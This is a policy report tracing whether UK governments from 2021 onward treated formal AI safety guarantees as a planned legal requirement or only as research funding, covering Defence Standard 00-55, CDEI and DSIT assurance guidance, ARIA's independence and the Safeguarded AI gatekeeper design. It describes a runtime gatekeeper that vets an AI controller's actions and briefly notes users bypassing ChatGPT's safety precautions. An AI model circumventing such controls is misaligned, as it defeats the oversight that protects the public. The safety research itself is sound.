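# Formal AI safety guarantees in UK government policy, 2021 to 2026: planned requirement or research funding?

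## What a formal guarantee is, and how a method becomes a legal requirement

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a precise written requirement or has at most a stated probability of breaking it. Engineers produce the proof through formal verification, which uses mathematics to check the system against the requirement, usually with a computer checking each step. British engineers have applied this decades-old technique to air traffic control software, smart cards and the protection system of a nuclear reactor (Jones and Thomas, 2020, *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*). Applying it to advanced AI is a much newer idea and still largely a research proposal.

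Since 2024 a British public agency has paid for some of that research. Over the same years, successive governments have discussed binding rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Did ministers ever treat formal guarantees as something developers might one day have to supply, or only as research worth funding?

Whether the government plans to require formal guarantees matters to developers because proof is hard to add to a finished product, so a company that expected such a rule would have to design for it years ahead. Regulators would need staff who can judge a mathematical model of the world as well as test results. A planned requirement would also guarantee researchers a market for their methods, which they otherwise have to persuade companies to adopt voluntarily.

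Three public bodies recur in this report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the government's AI policy for most of the period. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, studies and tests advanced models for the state. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research and chooses its projects independently of ministers.

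### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

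The world model is the least familiar of these. Without it, engineers can prove only facts about a program's inputs and outputs, for example that a dosing program never prints a number above 100. Whether a dose of 100 injures the patient depends on the patient, so a proof about injury must also describe the patient. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. It also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation.

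Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength of assurance, from level 0 to level 10, and regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, level 1 uses ad hoc tests, and levels in the middle of the scale use automated searches for failures. Level 9 gives sound bounds on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives proofs short enough for a person to read.

### A worked example: the electricity grid

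Balancing an electricity grid is one of the possible early demonstrations that Dalrymple (2024) lists in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind ARIA's programme. Suppose that an AI controller adjusts generation and storage, and that the public authority wants the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz all year. Write f(t) for the frequency at time t, M for the mathematical model of the grid, and C for the set of starting conditions that the model allows. The authority picks a tolerable yearly failure probability δ, say one in a thousand. The guarantee then reads:

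For every c in C: P_M,c [ f(t) < 49.5 or f(t) > 50.5 at some time t in the year ] ≤ δ

Engineers first write M, including its demand patterns, power stations and their breakdown rates. They state the frequency limits in the same language and train a controller. The verifier searches for a proof of the inequality, and a separate, much simpler program checks the proof. If the check succeeds, the bound holds for every starting condition in C, including those nobody tested.

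The subscript M carries most of the risk. Suppose the model treats two large power stations as failing independently, when in fact one storm can disable both. The proof remains valid mathematics, but the real grid may fail far more often than δ allows. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a controller that always satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Adding the permitted failure probability δ gives:

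P_real [ failure within the year ] ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. With ε at one in a billion, the bound is about 3.2 per cent, roughly 30 times the 0.1 per cent in the proof. With ε at one in a million, it rises to almost 100 per cent and is of no use to the authority. These are worst-case figures, since an error in the model need not push the frequency out of range. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the grid.

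A bad specification causes a different problem. The inequality constrains only frequency, so a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a city whenever supply ran short. In *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems*, a review for an American government laboratory, Williams (1992) noted that no proof can establish that a formal specification captures what the customer wanted. He added that the compiler, operating system and hardware can each make a machine behave differently from the verified program.

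In testing, by contrast, engineers run the controller in a finite number of situations and count the failures. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly failure probability is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 independent years without a failure, which no real grid can provide. A simulator can, but then the result depends on a model, as the proof does, and covers only the conditions the engineers sampled. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, cites a common requirement that flight-critical components fail with probability no greater than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. By the same arithmetic, confirming this would take about three billion missions without a failure.

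For general-purpose AI models, the list of situations has no natural end. Dalrymple argues that a clean result in current evaluations gives little confidence about prompts outside the test set, or about the elaborate software that users build around a model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testing can still expose a false assumption in the model that a proof relies on, which the proof itself cannot do. Williams quotes the software engineer David Parnas on this point and treats testing and proof as complementary.

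Critics can fairly ask whether anyone could model the economy, or a conversation with a stranger, well enough for this approach to work. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This answers the objection that proofs are uniquely vulnerable to wrong assumptions, but it doesn't show that a good enough model of human behaviour can be built. They also acknowledge that such a model may have to sacrifice either accuracy or intelligibility.

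### Five kinds of official commitment

A government can be interested in a method without intending to require it. The table lists five kinds of commitment, from weakest to strongest, and the evidence that would establish each. A compliance standard, in the fourth row, is a test that a developer must pass, or can pass, to show that it has met a legal duty.

| Commitment | What the government does | Evidence that would show it |
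|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names or describes the method in a document or speech | The passage itself |
| Research funding | Pays people to develop the method | A budget, a call for proposals, grants |
| Voluntary guidance | Recommends the method to developers, who remain free to ignore it | Published advice with no penalty attached |
| Stated plan for a standard | Announces that it intends to make the method a compliance standard | A ministerial statement, consultation or draft that ties the method to a duty |
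| Binding duty | Obliges developers to use the method | A law, licence condition or contract in force, with somebody to check it |

Each step down the table requires new evidence. A grant for research on proof is equally compatible with having a plan to require proof and having no such plan. To infer a plan, one would want a document that connects the research to a requirement, such as a consultation asking whether the funded method is ready to serve as a test of compliance.

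Who is speaking also matters. A minister can commit the government to a policy, though a later minister can change it. Officials who write guidance usually work within a policy that others have set, and they may include a technique because a specialist suggested it. ARIA may want a requirement but has no power to impose one. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, write that above some threshold of risk or capability, the burden of demonstrating safety guarantees should fall on developers. Dalrymple, the first author, gave ARIA as his affiliation, but this is a proposal in a research paper with seventeen authors, most of them at universities and none writing for a government department.

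Similar care is needed when a strategy does not mention formal verification. The government may have decided against it or chosen to leave technical methods to a later standard, or the drafter may never have heard of it. Only further evidence, such as a rejected consultation response or a minister's explanation, can show which explanation is right.

A binding demand can also begin with a regulator. Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system, and its software, about 100,000 lines of code, came from the American company Westinghouse without a formal specification. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the safety regulator, decided that the software needed formal verification. According to Jones and Thomas, the work ran from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, largely because the team had to translate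 the existing design documents into mathematics by hand. The case also shows why advance notice of such a rule would be so valuable to a developer.

Jones and Thomas also describe a more informal route. Before the air traffic service NATS commissioned a new control system, someone at a meeting Thomas attended objected to offering the Civil Aviation Authority formal proofs as safety evidence, because the regulator might then always expect them. NATS went ahead, but the worry was reasonable, because a voluntary practice can become an expectation before anyone writes a rule.

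### A British precedent: Defence Standard 00-55

The Ministry of Defence's Interim Defence Standard 00-55, dated 5 April 1991, covered the procurement of safety-critical software for military equipment. It "mandates the use of formal methods" (Bradley, 1993, *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*), the wider term for mathematical techniques of specifying and verifying software. The standard bound a supplier once the ministry wrote it into a contract. Although it was not an Act of Parliament, it had much the same effect on a company that depended on defence work.

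The standard took about a decade to develop. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, a study of the standard and its companion on hazard analysis, traces both to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s, followed by a controversial draft in 1989. On 11 April 1989, before that draft was released, an MP asked whether the standard would make formal methods mandatory. The defence minister Tim Sainsbury replied that consultation would settle the extent (Hansard, 1989). Later that month another MP asked why the ministry was not waiting for the international standard being prepared, and whether industry would have to obey both. Sainsbury replied that no adequate standard existed for defence equipment, and that consultation would decide how far contracts would apply the new one (Hansard, 1989). In the table's terms, this was a stated plan for a standard, but how binding it would be was still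 undecided.

According to Williams, the interim standard required suppliers to write the specification in both English and formal mathematics, and to check the mathematical version against the English one by prototyping or animation. They had to express the design formally, verify it against the specification, and then verify the code against the design. They could use only approved, validated compilers, and independent assessors had to review the result. The standard accepted either formal proof or "rigorous arguments" for verifying the design, so even this unusually strict text did not always require full proof.

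It also required less than the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. The published scope of the Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991) covered software development but not the safety of the whole system. A supplier had to show that a program matched its specification, but did not have to prove, for example, from a mathematical model of the sea and the weather, that a helicopter would land safely.

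Williams reports the general objection that formal methods were hard to learn and raised development costs unacceptably. Studies that the ministry itself had funded also indicated that proofs of correctness were expensive and perhaps not mature enough for large systems. ERCIM News (1998), writing about formal methods in general, described an industry that still found them too academic, too expensive and short of tools. Low uptake held back the technology, which in turn kept uptake low.

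Some of this proved too pessimistic. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* describes a shipboard system that advises crews on helicopter operations, the first attempt to meet all of the interim standard's requirements. About eight engineers built it in 1996 and 1997. They discharged some 9,000 verification conditions, the small theorems into which a tool breaks a proof about code, and found proof considerably more cost-effective than traditional testing at detecting faults. Chapman's account is not neutral, because he worked for Praxis, which developed the system and had a commercial interest in SPARK, the programming language used for it. The program was also small by present standards, at about 14,000 statements, and the team used proof to check only the safety-critical parts against the specification. For those parts they proved partial correctness, which means that any result the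 code delivers is right, but not that the code will always finish.

The standard changed at each revision. The 1989 draft listed eight approved formal methods; the 1991 text dropped the list but still required formal specification. Issue 2, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), widened the scope from safety-critical to safety-related software. A catalogue entry for the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT1)/2(1997)* (1997) lists a separate section for software at differing levels of safety integrity, which grade how much depends on the software working. Formal methods of specification and design remained part of the process, according to Escher Technologies, a software tools company.

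The larger change was to the companion standard, 00-56, which the ministry revised into what Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, calls a goal-based standard, which sets the result and leaves the supplier to choose and justify the means. On 29 April 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete, expecting 00-56 to provide guidance on software. That guidance "proved elusive", according to Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*. Because of this, and because 00-55 was still among the most frequently downloaded defence standards, the ministry decided to bring it back.

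The standard came back in a different form. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement arm, sets out five objectives for the new version. Suppliers must define safety requirements for the programmable parts of a system, preserve them as the design becomes more detailed, demonstrate that the system satisfies them, deal with unintended behaviour, and provide confidence in proportion to the risk. They can meet these objectives through existing open standards, including the civil aviation standard DO-178. A supplier may offer a formal proof, but none of the five objectives requires one. Similarly, a ministerial promise that AI developers will have to demonstrate safety would not by itself be a plan to require formal guarantees, because developers could demonstrate it in other ways.

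## 2021 to 2024: formal verification in the government's assurance guidance

British officials were writing about formal verification of AI about three years before ARIA began funding research on it. They discussed it as part of AI assurance, the government's term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The first detailed treatment was *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards*, an April 2021 blog post from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's advisory body on data and AI. The post divided assurance methods into compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, and risk assurance, which uses open-ended questions to examine how the system works and what harm it might do. It listed formal verification first among the compliance methods, ahead of audit, certification and accreditation.

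This placement is the earliest evidence for the view that officials were preparing a compliance standard. The post said that developers need compliance assurance to show that they have met standards, laws and regulations, and that ministers need it too. However, it also said that the main obstacle was AI's lack of commonly accepted standards, of which there were few. The CDEI doubted whether the standards international bodies were then producing were unambiguous enough to test a system against. A proof needs a precise requirement, so the shortage of standards affected formal verification more than most methods.

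### Where the CDEI expected proof to work

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, which ministers had promised in the National AI Strategy. It described how Britain could build, within five years, an industry of firms that check AI systems much as auditors check accounts. In the foreword, Chris Philp, the minister for tech and the digital economy, called for information and tools that would serve "as a market-based complement to more formal regulation", but did not mention formal verification.

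An extended version of the guidance, written for specialists, includes formal verification, which the CDEI defined as a method that "establishes whether a system satisfies some requirements using the formal methods of mathematics". The CDEI also listed eight other techniques: impact assessment, impact evaluation, risk assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, certification, conformity assessment and performance testing. It arranged the techniques along a spectrum from impact assessments, which rely on expert judgement about uncertain harms, to formal verification, which suits matters that an assessor can measure objectively and with a high degree of certainty. The CDEI called formal verification ineffective for ambiguous, subjective or uncertain subjects, and said that nobody could formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair.

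The remark about fairness is a little too sweeping. An engineer could prove that a lending model gives the same answer when only the applicant's sex changes, but not that this is the right definition of fairness. The CDEI seems to have had this second point in mind, since it noted that a fair outcome in marketing differs from one in medicine.

The CDEI's example of formal verification was Imandra, a company whose reasoning software is meant to prove properties of algorithms and explore how they might behave. The CDEI did not name any AI system that Imandra had verified or any property that it had proved.

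Near the end of the extended roadmap, the CDEI wrote that "we" should aim to adopt more efficient and scalable methods, "such as formal verification and automated testing", for aspects of AI that lend themselves to standards, including agreed benchmarks for accuracy. None of the three assurance publications that followed went as far. But the CDEI also advised standards bodies to start instead with common ways of measuring risk and with management standards, which govern how a company organises its work and can be met without proving anything about its software. It thought universal agreement on performance thresholds was unlikely.

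The CDEI also acknowledged that checking a system against a requirement has limits. It pointed out that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and that safe components can interact unsafely. It made these points about performance testing, but they apply equally to proof, as Williams had observed of formal specifications in 1992.

### A catalogue of techniques and a bank's mortgage model

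The March 2023 white paper on AI regulation set out five principles for existing regulators to apply. That June, the CDEI launched DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of examples of assurance in use that it had developed with the trade body techUK. The CDEI's launch post, *From principles to practice* (2023), explained that the principles describe outcomes and that assurance techniques help to test whether a system achieves them.

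The Portfolio kept the 2021 definition word for word and seven of the eight neighbouring techniques, omitting risk assessment. A table shows the stages of a system's life at which each technique is useful, and it lists the same four stages for formal verification as for performance testing, from modelling and design to live operation. The Portfolio did not say which kinds of AI system suit formal verification.

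Most of the collection consists of case studies that companies submit about their own work. Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon put the total at 72 in an updated edition. The UK government's search page for the collection offers formal verification as one of eleven filters, so officials had allowed for the technique. But the filter isn't evidence that companies were submitting proofs, and an entry could have nothing to do with proof.

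*Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, for example, describes how Advai, a testing company, tries to make a client's AI model fail. Advai tests the model on difficulties a person would think of, such as foggy, skewed or rotated images, and on small input changes that a person would not think of. It uses the failures to work out the limits within which the client can rely on the system. Advai does not prove any property of the model, and it acknowledges that its testing is "not exhaustive" and may miss some situations. Even so, it presents the method as serving four of the white paper's five principles, including safety. The safety principle evidently did not call for proof, since a company could claim to support it through testing.

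In February 2024 DSIT published *Introduction to AI assurance*, a guide for organisations new to the subject, with a foreword by Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. It describes six techniques that organisations should consider: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification. Certification and performance testing no longer have separate entries. The guide defines formal verification more loosely than before, as establishing whether a system satisfies specific requirements, "often using formal mathematical methods and proofs". Because of the word "often", this definition includes checks that involve no proof, which engineers would not normally call formal verification.

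The guide illustrates the technique with a bank that has updated an AI model for assessing mortgage applications. The bank hires a consultancy, which uses mathematical methods to check whether the update satisfies key requirements and reports any errors or risks. According to the guide, this ensures that the bank identifies any potential risks or errors before it uses the system. Formal verification cannot support so broad a claim, because a proof covers only requirements somebody has written down, and the example does not specify any.

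A bank might, for instance, require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Write s(x) for the score of applicant x. The requirement is then:

For all x and x′ that differ only in income, with income(x′) ≥ income(x): s(x′) ≥ s(x)

For some models, a verifier can determine whether this holds for every possible pair of applicants, which testing on past applications cannot do. The bank would still not know whether its borrowers will be able to repay.

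### What a proof about a neural network covers

Traditional formal methods start from source code, in which programmers have spelled out what a program does. Researchers at the University of York explain that source code does not fully specify how a machine learning system behaves, because its behaviour also depends on what it has learned. They describe research on formal methods for such systems as "in its infancy".

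One property that researchers can prove is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. Another University of York project considers a neural network that classifies inputs as fast or slow. For an input x₀ that the network labels correctly as fast, and a chosen distance δ, the guarantee is:

For all x′ within distance δ of x₀: label(x′) ≠ slow

A toy network shows how a verifier can establish this. Suppose that the network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers "fast" whenever the following margin is positive:

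m = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.4

If each number in the input (0.5, 0.3) can vary by up to 0.1, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, so m must lie between 0.2 and 1.0. This short calculation shows that m is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

If each number may vary by up to 0.25, the same arithmetic puts the lower limit of m at −0.1, and the verifier cannot give the guarantee. The network still answers correctly throughout the region, since m never falls below 0.1. The method misses this because it assumes that the sum and the difference can both be at their lowest together, although the sum is lowest when x₂ is small and the difference is lowest when x₂ is large. In bigger networks, this imprecision can accumulate from layer to layer. More exact methods avoid it but take much more computation.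 According to workshop slides published by CWI (2025), a Dutch research institute, verification can guarantee the absence of such misleading inputs, but neural networks are harder to verify because they are opaque and have so many dimensions.

Even a successful proof of this kind covers only one component near one input. In *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, a doctoral thesis on robotics software, Attala (2023) found that existing techniques dealt either with properties of a single component or with particular case studies. No defined method yet existed for verifying properties that may depend on every component of a robot, and Attala set out to develop one. The thesis appeared four months before DSIT published its introductory guide.

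It is also hard to decide what to prove about a general-purpose model. Suppose it must never give a stranger usable instructions for making a poison. This requirement cannot be expressed as a distance around a sample prompt, because people can request the same thing in prompts that share almost no words, and whether an answer is usable depends on chemistry and on the reader. In its slides, the ACPS Group at the University of Liverpool warns that human experts may find it impossible to write a complete specification for a learning system. The guaranteed-safe AI proposals use a mathematical model of the world outside the machine to try to address this difficulty. The definitions in the British guidance refer only to a system and its requirements, so they are closer to the York example than to what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

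DSIT's guide discussed frontier AI in a separate box. The box cited the Bletchley Declaration, which countries had signed at the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and named safety testing, evaluations, and accountability and transparency mechanisms as the relevant measures. It did not mention formal verification, which the guide associated with a bank's mortgage model.

### November 2024: a report on the assurance market

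The next publication, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), appeared after Labour had taken office and had a foreword by the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. It surveyed the market for assurance and planned its growth. It estimated that 524 firms supplied assurance in Britain, adding about £1.01 billion to the economy. Its main text does not name formal verification. The research included a survey of 1,347 business leaders. The report states that 98 per cent of firms were familiar with risk assessments, 94 per cent with performance testing and 35 per cent with red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, but it gives no figure for formal verification.

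This does not show that DSIT rejected formal verification. DSIT was writing about a market, and formal verification may have been too small a part of it to notice. DSIT also planned to move the Portfolio and the introductory guide, both of which still listed the technique, to a new online platform.

The report also repeated the new government's intention to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems. It argued that developers would need assurance to demonstrate compliance under any regulatory framework, but it did not connect the binding requirements to any particular technique. It promised the platform, a plan for expanding independent assurance (which became the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025), joint research with AISI and a guide to terminology.

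The platform was to include AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool on good organisational practice. DSIT hoped to build this tool into government procurement, which the Ministry of Defence had used in the 1990s to make formal methods binding on its suppliers.

### Was the guidance groundwork for a rule?

There is a reasonable case that formal verification was a planned requirement. The CDEI classed it as a compliance method from the start. In the extended roadmap, the CDEI noted that meeting a technical standard can create a presumption that a product meets the law, and quoted the European Union's draft AI Act to that effect. The Portfolio linked techniques to the white paper's principles. In its guide, DSIT told organisations that assurance would help them demonstrate compliance with existing regulation and "any relevant future" regulation, and advised them to anticipate likely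 requirements. Officials clearly expected assurance to support regulation, and they included formal verification in nearly all their lists of assurance techniques.

All of this guidance was voluntary, and the February 2024 guide acknowledged that Britain had no statutory AI regulation. Still, the CDEI advised adopting formal verification where standards allow, and DSIT advised considering it. DSIT also states that including a case study in the Portfolio does not amount to government endorsement of the technique or the company, but this disclaimer does not withdraw either piece of advice.

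A better objection is that the whole argument applies equally to compliance audits, which the CDEI also classed as a compliance method. If it showed a plan to require proof, it would also show a plan to require those audits. Most of it applies to bias audits and impact assessments too, although the CDEI put those under risk assurance. The documents are evidence of preparation for compliance in general, with formal verification as one possible means of meeting requirements precise enough to suit it. On the scale of official commitments from mention to binding duty, that is voluntary guidance. The next step would have required an official document to specify which duty a proof would satisfy, and for which systems.

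Others wanted the government to go further with assurance as a whole. In July 2024 *Assuring growth*, a briefing from the Social Market Foundation think tank, called for a three-year roadmap towards mandatory AI assurance standards. Four months later DSIT promised a roadmap, but this was for building a market of trusted assurance firms.

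## 2022 to 2024: ARIA funds research on formal guarantees

DSIT's guidance presented formal verification as one of several assurance techniques and illustrated it with a bank's mortgage model. A more ambitious idea is to prove what an AI system does in the world outside the computer. ARIA funded work on this in Britain through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme it launched in April 2024. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the University of Oxford's announcement of two of the grants, refers to ARIA as "the UK Government's" agency. Taxpayers do fund ARIA, but the phrase suggests a closer connection with ministers than the law provides.

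### What ministers control at ARIA

ARIA's powers come from the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which became law that February. Under the Act, ARIA is not a servant or agent of the Crown, but ministers still have several ways to influence it.

Ministers' most obvious control over ARIA is its funding. The Secretary of State may make grants to ARIA and attach conditions, and the government initially committed £800 million. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), such conditions typically concern sound financial management. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the department and ARIA work together, ARIA needed the Treasury to clear only one business case for its whole first multi-year settlement. Ministers therefore set ARIA's total budget,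 and ARIA decided to spend £59 million of it on Safeguarded AI.

Ministers also control much of the board. Non-executive members must outnumber executives, and the Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executives and can remove them on any grounds he or she considers appropriate. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser is automatically a member. The Secretary of State chose the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later executives, and the minister can veto them only on grounds of national security. A minister who disliked ARIA's general direction could use these powers to change its leadership, but not to replace one research programme with another.

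The exception is national security, where section 5 of the Act lets the Secretary of State give ARIA directions that he or she considers "necessary or expedient", and ARIA must obey them. The explanatory notes give the example of stopping an activity or a partnership, but the Act does not limit the power to stopping things. A government worried about advanced AI could plausibly use this power. Unlike an ordinary ARIA grant, a direction to develop a compliance test for AI developers would be strong evidence of what a minister wanted.

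The Act also allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". In its notes, the department predicted that ARIA would fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals. The Act prevents ministers from abolishing ARIA during its first ten years, to protect it from impatience.

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets members of the public request documents from public bodies. A House of Lords briefing in June 2021 said the exemption had worried MPs. ARIA must still publish the names of those it funds, except where national security prevents it, and send Parliament an annual report and audited accounts. Members of the public can use the Act to ask DSIT for its side of any correspondence about whether ministers should require formal guarantees, but they cannot use it to get ARIA's side. The public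 record of what ARIA wanted from government is therefore likely to be incomplete.

### What ministers told Parliament

Ministers defended ARIA's independence when the Commons debated the bill on 23 March 2021. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, said the bill "limits the ability for Ministers, as it should do, to intervene" in daily operations or direct funding decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, 2021). Two days later, his department said in a written answer that ARIA "will not have its research focus set by Ministers" (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*). In a later answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, the department added that it would not set criteria for the goals of ARIA's programme managers.

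Labour supported the bill but questioned this part of it. Daniel Zeichner asked which department would be ARIA's client. Ed Miliband pointed out that DARPA, the American military research agency, had an obvious client in the Department of Defense, whose purchasing power supported DARPA's work. He argued that ministers should choose ARIA's broad goals, though not its projects, because the priorities for spending £800 million should be decided democratically. Amanda Solloway, the junior minister who closed the debate, replied that ministers set the strategic direction of other funding programmes, but "ARIA has been set up specifically without those constraints". She wanted ARIA to be free to find partners in many sectors.

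Zeichner's question matters for formal guarantees because the Ministry of Defence could make Defence Standard 00-55 binding only because it was buying the software. ARIA does not buy AI models for the state, and the government declined to pair it with a department that would buy them.

In *My intervention in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill debate*, Redwood records asking the science minister, George Freeman, how much influence he expected to have over ARIA's plans and budgets. Freeman replied that ARIA had been "structured specifically to avoid meddling Ministers, even those with a good idea".

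After the Act passed, the government repeated the promise in two agreements. In *Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, the business secretary and the devolved administrations agreed to protect ARIA's autonomy, but described this as a statement of political intent that was not meant to be enforced in court. In the framework agreement, DSIT accepted that "ARIA, not ministers" would decide which programmes to run.

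A grant from ARIA is therefore weak evidence of a minister's view. If DSIT had run Safeguarded AI itself, the £59 million would at least show that a minister had approved the subject. Instead, a programme director proposed it, ARIA's leaders were responsible for the choice, and ministers had promised Parliament that they would not interfere. ARIA's tolerance of failure makes the evidence weaker still, because a department that expected to make a method compulsory would want a higher chance of success than ARIA's founders predicted. But ARIA's independence doesn't show that ministers opposed compulsory proof either, because a minister who favoured it could not ordinarily have ordered ARIA to fund research towards it.

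### Safeguarded AI at its launch

The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the programme's launch on 11 April 2024. ARIA said in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) that it would spend the £59 million over four years, and that quantitative approaches to AI safety had so far received very little research money. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", was the programme director and had spent five years working on mathematical approaches to trustworthy AI. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, later joined as scientific director.

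Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each a common objection to overcome:

- **Tools**, which ARIA called "scaffolding", would answer the objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Researchers would build a shared language for models, specifications and proofs, with software that people who aren't mathematicians could use.
- **Machine learning** would answer the objection that a provably safe system could not compete commercially. Researchers would train a controller for an important complex system, at least in simulation, and show that it had verified safety bounds and also outperformed uncertified rivals.
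- **Applications** would answer the objection that nobody would adopt such systems. The aim was to have an organisation use one in its real operations.

The shared language had to cover many kinds of model, because the systems being modelled affect one another. A lockdown during an epidemic, for example, changes the demand for electricity, so a model of the disease may have to connect with a model of the grid. The language also had to represent different kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know how often a power station breaks down but have no reliable way to estimate the probability of a new type of cyberattack. A verifier can use the breakdown rate as a probability but has to assume the worst case for the attack.

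Dalrymple wanted researchers to develop the tools in public, under open licences, and the machine learning in a secure environment. He wanted the secrecy because he thought a successful method would reduce accidents but also make misuse easier. A system that reliably meets its specification will also meet a harmful one.

ARIA opened the programme's first funding call, for theory, with £3.5 million for the first year. It expected to make 10 to 16 awards and promised applicants a decision on 10 July 2024. Dalrymple had planned to leave work on practical applications until last, but moved it forward after critics urged him to learn what industries needed. His programme page from late 2024 listed £5.4 million for the first phase of this work, in which teams would gather requirements, data and benchmarks. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would take part. ARIA also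 offered £3.4 million for social and political research, such as how people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks, and the programme later funded six teams.

The largest planned award was £18 million for machine learning, which ARIA intended to give to a single non-profit organisation. According to Dalrymple's list of past calls, ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, but later cancelled this part of the programme when it changed direction.

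### The gatekeeper, step by step

The original design centred on the gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI agent take only actions that have been shown to meet the safety specification. Dalrymple proposed to build it from frontier AI models.

Engineers start with the model of the grid. AI assistants propose parts of it from spreadsheets, engineering drawings, scientific papers and sensor records, and human experts correct and audit those parts. The experts must be able to understand the finished model, because every later proof depends on it.

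People with a stake in the system then agree what counts as harm and how much risk they will accept. Their specification can be subtler than a limit on the grid's frequency. Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing:

P [ harmed with the controller, but unharmed if it does nothing ] ≤ δ

Under this rule, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the controller. A blackout that a more capable controller could have prevented does not count either, so the public authority would need to set separate performance requirements.

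Next, developers train the controller while a verifier looks for situations in which the controller breaks the specification. Those situations go into the training data. Other AI models then search for a proof and produce a certificate for the proof checker. Engineers have verified the checker separately, so they don't have to trust the AI model that found the proof.

Some checks take place while the controller is running. Let x be the current state of the grid and a the action that the controller proposes. Let V(x, a) be the verifier's upper bound on the probability that the frequency leaves its permitted range if the controller takes action a and a cautious backup controller then takes over. With a threshold τ, one version of the gatekeeper's rule is:

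If V(x, a) ≤ τ, carry out a. Otherwise, switch to the backup.

The backup balances the grid less efficiently, but it has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. If the gatekeeper approves the first action, and approves no more than n actions in a year, the probability of a failure that year is at most nτ. If the controller acts once a second, as before, τ can be at most about three in a hundred billion to keep the yearly probability below one in a thousand. The verifier would have to establish that bound every second, within a second. This is demanding, but Dalrymple points out that it can be much easier than checking every possible situation in advance.

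The software also compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions. This offers some protection against a false assumption in the model, such as that the two power stations are independent. Engineers might notice early that the grid was departing from the model, although a sudden storm could cause a blackout before there was any other sign.

Dalrymple relaxed the required strength of proof before the programme had produced results. After publishing the first version of his thesis in February 2024, he widened the machine-learning work to include some estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees". Such an estimate approaches the right answer as the computer does more work, but the guarantee does not limit the error when the computer stops. On the scale of verifiers that Dalrymple and colleagues devised, this change admitted level 7, just below the levels they regard as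 strong. The change made the research more feasible, but a regulator would find it hard to base a legal test on an estimate with an unknown error.

### The promised demonstration

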